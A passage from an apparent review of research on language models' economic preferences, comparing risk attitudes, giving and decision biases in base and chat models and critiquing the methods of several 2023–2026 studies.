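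The error grows during post-training. For OLMo-2, on a similar set of tasks, it was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Jang and colleagues also moved the base model's parameters part of the way towards the instruction-tuned ones while keeping the prompt fixed. The error rose more the further they moved the parameters, which suggests that the increase comes from the parameters rather than the prompt's wording.

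A chat model asked 100 times for its own gift may thus give the same answer every time, yet still estimate well how people's gifts are distributed. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found this pattern in six base–chat pairs on survey questions. The base models better reproduced the spread of people's answers when they generated individual responses, while the chat models were generally better at predicting the spread when asked for it directly. Neither result measures the model's own choice, so researchers studying preferences have to state which question they asked.

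### Token probabilities as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use token probabilities to estimate utility directly. A language model gives every token i a score u(i), called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and τ is the temperature. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s for a chooser whose utility includes a random element. In that random utility model, associated with Daniel McFadden, the chooser picks the option with the highest value of u(i) + τε(i), where each ε is an independent draw from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel. The two agree exactly, and the proof is short:

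1. Option i wins if, for every rival j, ε(j) is below (u(i) − u(j))/τ + ε(i).
2. A Gumbel draw falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). For a given ε(i), multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals gives the chance that i wins.
3. Averaging over ε(i), with the substitution t = exp(−ε(i)), leaves the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Here K is the sum of exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ) over all j including i, so 1/K is the softmax formula.

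Economists have to infer people's utility, u, from their choices, but they can read u directly from an open-weight model. The only random element in the model's choices is the noise that the software adds when it draws a token.

The equivalence holds for every token a model produces, so even the word after "The capital of France is" has a "utility" in this sense. It therefore doesn't show that models have preferences. The economic reading could be justified if the scores behave like utilities when the menu changes, which Buchanan and Foster go on to test.

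The researchers gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". Seven of the models are open-weight and five are closed, among them GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. For the closed models, they mostly sampled repeated choices. They also presented the pairs in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels a constant advantage for the first position. The six tests below are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means full agreement with the test's requirement.

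| Test | Requirement | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the options on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the choice passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choosing A over B and B over C implies choosing A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
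| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their relative odds unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds when adding an option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged. Suppose a model chooses a safe fund and a growth fund half the time each, and the researcher adds a third fund with a lower return and more risk than either. If the model now picks the safe, growth and third funds 45, 45 and 10 percent of the time, the condition holds because the odds between the original two are still even, although the model sometimes picks a bad fund. If the shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the odds have become 2 to 1, so the condition fails and the model scores 0.67 on this test. A bank could then steer the model towards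 the safe fund by adding the third fund.

A score of 0.122, the average for Google's Gemma 4, corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. But the test gives lower scores to models with stronger preferences. If every logit doubles, a disturbance that used to double the odds now quadruples them. Gemma 4 has the largest logit gaps of the twelve models and the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest gaps and the highest score. The ranking therefore partly reflects how strongly each model favours one option over another, not just how consistent it is.

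Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows position bias in choices between different portfolios, although they write that the bias appears only when the two portfolios are identical, which would make it harmless. They counted how often an open-weight model picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places. The model never did this when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it did so in 14 percent of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42 percent of pairs with nearly equal estimated utility. Position therefore matters most in the close decisions that a study of preferences is designed to measure.

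To estimate risk attitudes, the researchers assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. This is the average of x − βx² over the possible returns x, and a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve estimates were positive, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a choice between a return of 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30, and a return of 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10. The two are equally good at a β of about 0.0046, so Qwen leans towards the riskier portfolio and Ministral towards the safer one.

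These leanings are weak. The probability of a choice also depends on how far a one-point difference in V moves the logits, a scale that Buchanan and Foster estimate separately. With both estimates and a temperature of 1, the formula predicts that Qwen picks the riskier portfolio about 60 percent of the time and Ministral picks the safer one about 64 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B has a fairly high β of 0.009, but its predicted rate of picking the safer portfolio is only about 54 percent. Calling Llama "risk-averse" accurately describes the average direction of its choices but is little help in predicting any one answer.

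The estimates also depend on wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact table, Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral. That drop is larger than the gap between the most and least risk-averse models in the main experiment. With a neutrally worded paragraph, Llama's β was 0.0058. Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to about 0.0043 with either rewording, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. When four models were allowed to reason first, β fell in two and rose in two, and the estimated position bias grew in all four.

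Finally, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of β. On new portfolio menus, the model with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the model with a target of 0.0045 had one of 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals. Their own standard errors put both targets just outside, but the misses are too small to matter in practice.

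They also present the fine-tuned models as more consistent. Both became almost indifferent to position, but the training directly penalised position bias and changes in the odds when a third option appeared. In an earlier version without most of those penalties, the models scored 0.587 and 0.355 for independence of irrelevant alternatives, well below the original model's 0.920. With the penalties, the near-risk-neutral model reached 0.948 and the more risk-averse one only 0.800. Teaching a model a utility function therefore doesn't by itself make its choices consistent. They also tested the new risk attitudes only on portfolios of the same kind as those used in training.

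All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study are chat models, despite the word "innate" in its title. They use "base model" to mean the instruct model before their own fine-tuning. Their results show that chat models have measurable attitudes to risk, but not how much of those attitudes came from post-training.

### System prompts and small rewordings

Chat models add another variable that base models lack, the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that developers usually put before the user's message. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight chat models in the dictator game with eight system prompts, ranging from none to long, circulating prompts attributed to commercial assistants. They wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each ten times, for up to 100 observations per setting.

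Most models centred on an equal split. Short instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually changed little, but the long prompt associated with DeepSeek's assistant made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt associated with Grok had a similar effect on those two, while Claude's hardly changed anything. None of these prompts is about dividing money. The effect resembles the transfer conjectured for training data, except that the models' parameters stay the same.

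Gemini also gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It tended to give away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people give a smaller share as the sum grows.

The evidence on individual models is weaker. Each model converted its own written answers into amounts, so a model that misread its answers would distort its result. The researchers also excluded refusals and unreadable conversions. The paper describes Llama and DeepSeek as responsive to system prompts in one passage and as stable in another. The overall sensitivity to system prompts doesn't depend on those two models, and it complicates any comparison of base and chat models. A chat model that gives half under one system prompt and 80 percent under another doesn't have a single gift to compare with its base model's. Researchers can compare only the gift under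 a stated prompt or the range across several.

### Whose choice a base model makes

A base model imitates many writers, so its choices may not reflect any one chooser's preferences. Suppose half the writers of a certain kind of text always take the safe gamble and half always take the risky one. A base model that imitates them well gives each option a probability of 0.5. A single chooser who is indifferent between the gambles would also choose each with probability 0.5. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking each question in a fresh session.

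A second choice in the same text could distinguish a model imitating a mixture of writers from an indifferent chooser. If the text shows that its writer took the safe gamble, the imitating model should favor the cautious option in the next decision too, while an indifferent chooser would still give each option a probability of 0.5. The second question would have to look different from the first, since a base model might otherwise repeat the pattern. None of the studies discussed here includes this test.

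A mixture of consistent writers can also fail the consistency tests. Suppose three equally common writers rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. A model that reproduces those shares violates transitivity, although none of the writers does. Buchanan and Foster's test of independence of irrelevant alternatives is more informative because it adds a portfolio that is worse than both others. Writers who never choose such a portfolio should ignore it, so adding it wouldn't change the odds between the other two in a mixture of those writers. If the odds do change, the model is doing something other than averaging such writers.

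*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a shift towards equal splits would mainly be a change in which character answers. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character.

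Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that the characters a model plays share some of the mechanisms behind their choices. They argue that models can be said to have preferences because they reliably choose some tasks over others. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, they looked for a direction in the internal activations that predicts those choices. A direction found while the model played the helpful assistant also predicted the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. In Gemma, the researchers could change choices by shifting the activations along that direction. A model may therefore not need separate mechanisms for each character's preferences, though the experiments tested choices between tasks, and choices between sums of money could work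 differently.

"Shift" is safest as a description of behaviour, meaning that post-training changed the probabilities of the choices on a given prompt. This could happen because the model imitates cautious writers more, because it answers with what an assistant should recommend instead of what a writer would do, or because it has become less responsive to possible gains. It is reasonable to call the change a shift in preference if it persists across wordings, stakes and tasks that share the same trade-off. If it appears with only one phrasing, it is better described as a change in the answer to that phrasing.

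### Checks for a sound comparison

A comparison that attributes a shift in economic choices to post-training needs at least these checks:

- A true base checkpoint. Model names can mislead here. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B is a chat model and Qwen3-4B-Base is its base model, while Google marks the base versions of Gemma 3 with "pt" and the chat versions with "it".
- Matched formats. The answer should come at the same point for both models, and the difference should survive when both get plain text and when both get the chat template. The study should also state the system prompt and use several neutral wordings.
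- Reordered options. Each menu should appear in every order, and the researchers should report how often the order decided the choice, because averaging over orders hides it.
- Refusals and other non-answers, reported separately for each model. For token probabilities, the equivalent figure is the share of probability on the valid answers.
- A control model fine-tuned on neutral data. Any further training changes a model's parameters and might move its choices. Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained further on a large amount of text and code without targeting instructions. It drew from the requested distributions slightly better than the base model, with an error of 0.168 against 0.203, while the chat model's error was 0.540. For economic choices, a closer control would be the same base model fine-tuned on ordinary requests about, say, cooking or grammar, in the same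 chat format and with the same amount of training. If that model becomes just as cautious or generous, the content of the preference data can't be the main cause.

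## Risk-taking before and after post-training

Ouyang and colleagues claim that training a language model to be more ethical makes it more cautious with money. They measured the risk attitudes of 50 models, then fine-tuned five chat models on examples of helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) answers and repeated the tests. Risk-taking fell, dramatically in one model, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the ethical content from other effects of the fine-tuning. Direct comparisons of base and chat models show a smaller and less certain shift.

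### Fifty models and five tasks

The five tasks include the 10-dollar bet and the six-gamble menu described earlier. In the other three, a model classifies itself as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, or divides 100 dollars between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond by giving a score from 0 (nothing in the fund) to 10 (everything in the fund). The fund returns 9.08 percent a year on average with a standard deviation of 17.93 percent, and the bond returns 4.25 percent with a standard deviation of 1.98 percent.

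Nearly all of the 50 are chat models, and their choices vary widely. In the bet, Gemma 2 9B staked nothing, GPT-4o staked 3.39 dollars on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked 9.56. The 50 models staked an average of 4.34 dollars, or 43 percent of the money. In the most comparable human study, women staked 40 percent and men 61 percent. On the menu, the models' average choice falls between options C and D, while the average person in Trustlab chose something close to the third option. On these two tasks, chat models as a group were not unusually cautious by human standards.

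Ouyang and colleagues describe each model as having a stable "risk persona". The evidence for this is fairly good within a single task. When they multiplied the stakes by 100, the original ranking of the models explained 95 percent of the variation in the new ranking on the fund task, and about half on the bet and menu tasks.

Across tasks, the evidence is much weaker. In the published averages, a model's stake in the bet and its choice on the menu are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). Zephyr 7B rated its willingness to take risks at 8.11 out of 10, the highest of any model, but called itself risk-averse 99 percent of the time. Gemma 2 9B staked nothing in the bet but put 6.97 out of 10 in the index fund. In regressions by Ouyang and colleagues, self-descriptions do predict behaviour in the expected direction, but which self-description predicts it varies by task.

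Models that placed higher in a public safety ranking by the company Enkrypt AI tended to be more cautious, but the relationship was weak. Safety rank explained about 9 percent of the variation in risk rank for the self-rating (R² = 0.091) and 8 percent for the fund task (R² = 0.084). The models also differ in size, age and developer, any of which could produce a correlation this weak.

### Fine-tuning on 178 examples

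Ouyang and colleagues tested for a causal effect by fine-tuning models on a dataset from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The dataset contains 58 examples about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty. Each example pairs a request with a good and a bad answer, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb and instructions for making one.

The experiment used only supervised training, so it doesn't test RLHF or DPO. The five starting models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Ouyang and colleagues call them "base models", but all five had already gone through post-training. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a little extra training on a chat model, not the effect of turning a base model into a chat model.

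Mistral changed the most. The researchers trained a separate version of it on each of the dataset's three parts and a fourth on all three together. The table shows average answers at the original stakes, with the menu's options numbered from 1 (A) to 6 (F).

| Task | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
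| Bet, dollars out of 10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Menu, 1 to 6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three parts took less risk on every task. (The paper's text gives the original menu score as 4.05, but its results table lists that figure for the harmless version.) Under the utility formula, a stake of 5.65 dollars implies an r of about 0.12, and a stake of 1.05 dollars implies about 0.6. Option B, which this version always chose at the original stakes, implies an r between 1.2 and 3.5. Estimates of how cautious the model is therefore still differ across tasks.

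Training on the helpful examples alone raised both the model's self-rated willingness to take risks and the share invested in the index fund. Training on the honest examples alone also raised the share in the fund. All four fine-tuned versions still chose the label "risk-averse" for themselves in every one of 100 runs. For the helpful version, that label conflicts with its self-rating of 7 out of 10, which is a good reason to give little weight to the label a model gives itself.

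With 100 or 1,000 dollars to invest, the version trained on all three parts staked nothing in any run. No finite value of r can produce this. The bet makes money on average, and the risk hardly matters for a very small stake, so the formula always gives a stake above zero.

### Prompts that failed to restore risk-taking

Ouyang and colleagues next added a system prompt telling each version of Mistral that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The average stakes in the 10-dollar bet were as follows.

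| Version | Risk-loving | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.76 | 7.16 | 1.78 |
| Harmless | 9.00 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| Helpful | 8.62 | 6.85 | 3.92 |
| Honest | 4.01 | 4.10 | 4.33 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution that prompts can't easily override, but this fits only some of the versions. The harmless version followed the prompts more closely than the original did. Its bets differed by 8.90 dollars between the risk-loving and risk-averse prompts, compared with 6.98 dollars for the original. If ethical training generally made caution resistant to instructions, training on the harmless examples should have narrowed this gap at least somewhat.

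The version trained on all three parts staked 1.05 dollars without any instruction and nothing when told to be risk-loving. Ignoring the instruction would not explain this drop, because the stake would then have stayed at about a dollar. On the menu, the model chose option B every time under all three prompts. Its self-rating rose from 4.08 when told to be risk-averse to 6.22 when told to be risk-loving, so the prompt still affected its answers.

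These results look more like fixed answers than a strong dislike of risk. A model that always answers B might have a bias toward that label, regardless of the option it marks. Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the labels in the self-description task, but they don't mention doing so for the menu. Any such bias isn't absolute, because the average choice was 2.62 when the stakes were multiplied by 100.

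### Whether ethics caused the caution

Ouyang and colleagues pooled the five models and regressed the change in risk-taking on the change in each model's score on the ethics questions. A gain of 10 percentage points in that score was associated with a fall of 81 cents in the bet, 0.45 points in the self-rating, 0.51 steps on the menu and 0.26 points in the fund task. They summarise this as a 2 to 8 percent reduction in risk appetite for every 10 percent increase in "ethicality".

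The regression uses more than 2,000 answers per task, but the change in ethics takes only five values, one for each model. Averaged over the three sets of questions, these are roughly −2 points for GPT-4o, 11 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 for Qwen, 37 for Llama and 47 for Mistral. The standard errors are clustered by model, which is the usual correction, but it is unreliable with five clusters.

The ethics score is also a doubtful measure. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Before fine-tuning, Mistral scored 56 percent on harmlessness, 50 percent on helpfulness and 47 percent on honesty, and Llama scored 52, 59 and 49 percent. Meta had already given Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extensive safety training, so its near-chance scores suggest that the test depends on something besides ethics, perhaps familiarity with the format. Some models may also change more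 than others under the same fine-tuning. They would then gain more on the ethics questions and shift more on the risk tasks, even if neither change caused the other.

A control model fine-tuned on neutral text would help settle this, but the paper describes none. The regression's constant would be a partial substitute, since it estimates the shift in a model whose ethics score didn't change, but the results table doesn't give its value. The only check on the training text concerns the word "risk", which appears in some harmlessness examples but in none of the helpfulness or honesty examples, so the word alone is unlikely to have caused the shift.

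Mistral also changed in ways unrelated to ethics. Its score fell from 70 to 17 percent on questions about sentiment and from 33 to 10 percent on riddles. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the drop in sentiment may have made the model more pessimistic. But the score counts correct answers, so the drop could equally mean that the model became worse at the task. The other four models showed no comparable drop, and Qwen's sentiment score rose from 39 to 61 percent.

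The survey of 50 models includes two altered versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Developers trained the RR version further to stop it from producing harmful output. A hobbyist modified the other version, MopeyMule, to sound gloomy and unenthusiastic.

| Model | Calls itself risk-averse | Self-rating | Bet | Menu | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32% | 7.02 | 4.26 | 4.98 | 6.76 |
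| RR | 52% | 7.00 | 4.16 | 5.00 | 7.05 |
| MopeyMule | 100% | 4.55 | 0.66 | 5.13 | 1.93 |

The safety-trained version made almost the same choices as the original. The gloomy version resembled the fully fine-tuned Mistral on everything except the menu. Neither is a proper control, because their makers used different methods from each other and from Ouyang and colleagues. They still show that a model can become safer without becoming much more cautious, and that changing a model's tone can be enough to make it stake almost nothing.

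Refusals may also account for part of the change. After fine-tuning, the models were less likely to name a level of risk, so the researchers raised the number of runs from 100 to 500. Only 2,131 of the 2,500 answers to the bet were usable. Betting nothing is different from refusing to answer, but training on refusals could plausibly make both more likely.

### Forecasts from earnings calls

Ouyang and colleagues also looked for the same caution in a realistic task. They gave the five versions of Mistral transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for S&P 500 firms from 2015 to 2019. Each version had to judge how the firm planned to change its capital spending over the next year. Answers ranged from "decrease substantially", scored −1, to "increase substantially", scored 1, with both "no change" and "no information provided" scored 0. The researchers split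 each transcript into chunks and averaged the scores.

The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version, 0.043 for the helpful one, 0.009 for the honest one and 0.001 for the version trained on all three parts. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the last figure as excessive caution and warn that such models could lead firms to invest too little. But at least half of that version's scores are exactly zero, meaning its answer was either that spending wouldn't change or that the text contained no information. Because both answers score zero, a cautious forecast can't be distinguished from a failure to find the answer. The question also asks what managers plan to do, not whether they should invest.

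The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted firms' actual spending two quarters later. The original model's coefficient was 0.061, with borderline significance. The coefficients were clearly significant for the versions trained only to be harmless (0.45), helpful (0.40) or honest (0.53). The version trained on all three had a coefficient of 0.30, which was not statistically significant. Ouyang and colleagues argue from this that some alignment improves forecasts and too much ruins them.

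These coefficients are hard to compare because the scores have very different spreads. A one-standard-deviation change in the score predicts a change in spending nearly three times as large for the harmless and helpful versions as for the original, and about twice as large for the honest version. The practical gain is small in every case. The regressions explain 87.3 percent of the variation in spending whichever model's score is used, because past spending and fixed differences between firms account for most of it.

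A further test covered all five models and 500 transcripts. The starting models gave positive forecasts, and the fine-tuned versions gave forecasts near zero, whether the prompt cast the model as an outside investor or a manager of the firm. This held for GPT-4o too, although its ethics score had fallen slightly, so something about the fine-tuning other than a higher ethics score must have lowered its forecasts.

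### Base and chat models compared directly

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each as a base model and in its instruct version, with the Grable–Lytton questionnaire, which financial planners use to assess clients. The questionnaire has 13 multiple-choice items, and a higher total score means more tolerance for risk. One item offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 or a 5 percent chance of $100,000.

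Each model answered with neutral instructions, when told to play an aggressive investor, and when told to play a cautious one. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 |

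Under neutral instructions, the chat model scored lower in both pairs, by 2.1 points for Llama and 4.2 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues class all four scores as average, although Qwen's chat model is at the bottom of that range. For comparison, the cautious instructions lowered the Llama chat model's score by 11 points.

Even this small drop has other possible explanations. A model that picked answers at random would also score somewhere in the middle, so the base models' scores may not reflect any attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues used different prompt formats for instruct and non-instruct models, and they do not report reordering the answer options. In the game-show item, the lettered options run from safest to riskiest, so a preference for early letters would look like caution.

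The effect of the instructions is clearer. Post-training made both models easier to steer towards or away from risk, widening the gap between the aggressive and cautious scores from 10 points in base Llama to 27 in its chat model, and from 20 to 29 in the Qwen pair. Ouyang and colleagues report the opposite, a lasting caution, but the results are compatible if the resistance to instructions came from their particular 178 examples. The original Mistral, which had already been through its developer's post-training, followed risk instructions readily, and only some of the further fine-tuning stopped it from doing so.

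### Consistent choices between lotteries

Wang and colleagues also generated 20,000 choices between two lotteries. In half of these choices, the lotteries had equal expected payoffs. They fitted several families of utility function to each model's choices and checked how often the best one predicted held-out choices. When expected payoffs differed, accuracy rose from 69.6 percent for base Llama to 93.9 percent for its chat model, and from 74.9 to 82.7 percent for Qwen. When expected payoffs were equal, accuracy rose from 63.9 to 83.0 percent for Llama.

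The better fit for Llama means that the chat model's choices were more predictable, not that they were more cautious. If a model picks its favoured lottery only 70 percent of the time, no utility function can correctly predict its choices much more than 70 percent of the time. Post-training often concentrates probability on fewer answers, and that alone would improve the fit.

For the Llama chat model, the best-fitting function is Epstein–Zin utility, designed to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. These lotteries involve no delay, so only the risk part matters, and the function ranks lotteries in essentially the same order as the r formula. The estimate corresponds to an r of 3.5, which on the six-gamble menu is the border between the sure amount and the next safest option. That is far more cautious than the model's "average" questionnaire score suggests. On the menu itself,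 its predecessor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged close to option E, which implies an r below 0.5.

These estimates cannot show whether post-training raised Llama's r. The fitting method starts with an assumed range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow it. For base Llama, the range started with a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and ended with 0.91 and 0.59. The base model's choices contained almost no information about r, so there is no useful base estimate to compare with the chat model's 3.5.

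The estimates for Qwen are also of little use. They suggest a slight fall in r, from 0.66 to 0.56, with a wide margin of error for the base model. But the published accuracies for the base and chat models are identical to two decimal places for six of seven utility functions. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so at least some of the figures are probably copying errors.

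Wang and colleagues also write in their abstract that "RLHF-aligned" models fit utility functions poorly. They seem to mean Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. The Llama and Qwen chat models also had preference training but fit better than their base versions, so the results aren't evidence that preference training makes choices less consistent.

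### Training towards a target attitude

Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a chosen attitude to risk. They simulated choosers with six utility functions and recorded which lottery each one picked. Three of the functions use the r formula, with r set to 1, 0.71 and −5. An r of −5 represents an extreme taste for risk, under which a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth as much as a certain $89.

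Fine-tuning helped models imitate the simulated chooser, but showing them up to 40 of its choices in the prompt didn't. For the chooser with an r of 1, base Llama matched 80.1 percent of new choices after instruction tuning and 92.3 percent after DPO. The simulated choices include some randomness, so even the correct formula predicts only 94.3 percent of them. Both base and chat models could learn the targets.

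DPO usually did better than instruction tuning, but the comparison may not be fair. According to the paper's appendix, the instruction-tuning data included the chooser's random deviations, while DPO training always used the higher-utility option as the better answer. The measure also favours DPO, because a model that reproduced a chooser's 70–30 split would match the chooser's decisions less often than one that always picked the more likely option.

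The new risk attitudes carried over only partly to other tasks. When choosing among four lotteries, the DPO models matched the target in 71 to 94 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The differences on the Grable–Lytton questionnaire were modest.

| Model | Before | Target r = −5 | Target r = 0.71 | Target r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 27.76 | 30.92 | 26.28 | 26.14 |
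| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.64 | 28.92 | 25.20 | 24.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 26.92 | 29.56 | 26.66 | 26.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.72 | 28.14 | 23.56 | 22.46 |

Moving the target from an extreme taste for risk to moderate caution changed the score by only 3.6 to 5.7 points. The questionnaire is probably only loosely related to choices between lotteries, so neither predicts the other well. If the two are closely related, the drop of 2.1 to 4.2 points from base to chat model is more substantial than it looks.

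Wang and colleagues also gave the Qwen base model and its trained versions a questionnaire on risks in five areas of life. The model trained to be risk-loving reported more willingness to take financial risks and rated them as less dangerous. Its answers about ethics, health, recreation and social life changed much less. Training on lotteries had little effect on attitudes to unethical behaviour, whereas Ouyang and colleagues argue that training on ethics strongly affects attitudes to money. Both could be true, because the effect need not run in both directions.

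### The certainty and decoy effects

An earlier paper, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), tested whether post-training makes models inconsistent about risk in the way people are. It used a classic pair of choices that demonstrates the certainty effect. Many people prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second choice offers the same amounts with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility should prefer the same amount both times, however cautious they are.

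The score is the share of choices for the $3,000 option when it is certain, minus the share when it isn't. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for an instruction-tuned successor and 0.67 for a later version with RLHF. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. For Google's T5, it rose from 0.09 to 0.17, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Results for the decoy effect were more mixed. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, such as a phone that costs more than a rival and has a lower rating. Like the inferior portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test, it shouldn't affect the choice between the other options, but people often favour the one it resembles. When the decoy resembled the more expensive product, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.24 in Mistral but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 in T5. When it resembled the cheaper one,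 the score hardly changed in Mistral and rose from −0.15 to 0.20 in T5.

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce or amplify biases such as the decoy effect and the certainty effect. But a base model can score zero for bias because it ignores the question. In the decoy task, for example, the original GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. When the researchers showed base Mistral a few unrelated questions to demonstrate the format, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned model's score without examples. Mistral had apparently acquired the effect in pretraining. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

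In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each fine-tuning run three times with different random seeds, then scored the models on 32 biases. Models that shared a base model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. A comparison of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each fine-tuned on the same two datasets, supported this.

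The study concludes that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies how they appear. Its design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, but OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the similarity between models with the same pretraining could come partly from their shared architecture. The experiments test instruction tuning but not preference training.

The follow-up also shows that instruction tuning doesn't always strengthen the preference for certainty. In the developers' own versions, OLMo's certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13, so the tuned model chose the 3,000-dollar option less often when that option was certain.

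### Losses and delays

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In the version that Wang and colleagues used as a training target, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 · x^0.88. Someone who values money this way would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least $251.

Loss aversion could also explain a stake of zero in the 10-dollar bet. Suppose a chooser values each dollar gained at one dollar and each dollar lost at λ dollars. The bet is then worth 0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 × λ per dollar staked. This is negative once λ exceeds 1.23, so the chooser stakes nothing, whatever the sum available. On the six-gamble menu, where every payoff is a gain, the same chooser would pick E or F. MopeyMule comes close to this pattern, with an average stake of 66 cents and an average menu choice of 5.13. The fully fine-tuned Mistral doesn't,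 because it also chose a safe option on the menu.

Wang and colleagues' lotteries can't measure how loss-averse a model already is, because all the payoffs are gains. For training, they therefore counted any payoff below 500 dollars as a loss. After DPO, the six models they trained matched 85 to 93 percent of the simulated loss-averse choices, compared with 94.7 percent for the correct formula. So models can learn this kind of loss aversion from examples, but the result doesn't show whether ordinary post-training teaches it. The follow-up by Itzhak and colleagues covers 32 biases, including loss aversion, which has 1,000 test cases. Their main finding is about the pattern across all the biases, which could stay much the same even if the loss aversion score rose or fell.

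Patience is a separate preference, and neither main study of risk measures it. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept to choices in a single period. Wang and colleagues estimate a discount factor, the weight on future payoffs relative to present ones, of 0.999 for the Llama chat model. Without delays, the discount factor hardly affects which lottery the formula ranks higher, so this estimate is not evidence of near-perfect patience. A proper test would offer both models in a base–chat pair a choice between 100 dollars today and a larger sum later, and vary the sum and the delay.

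### The size and reach of the shift

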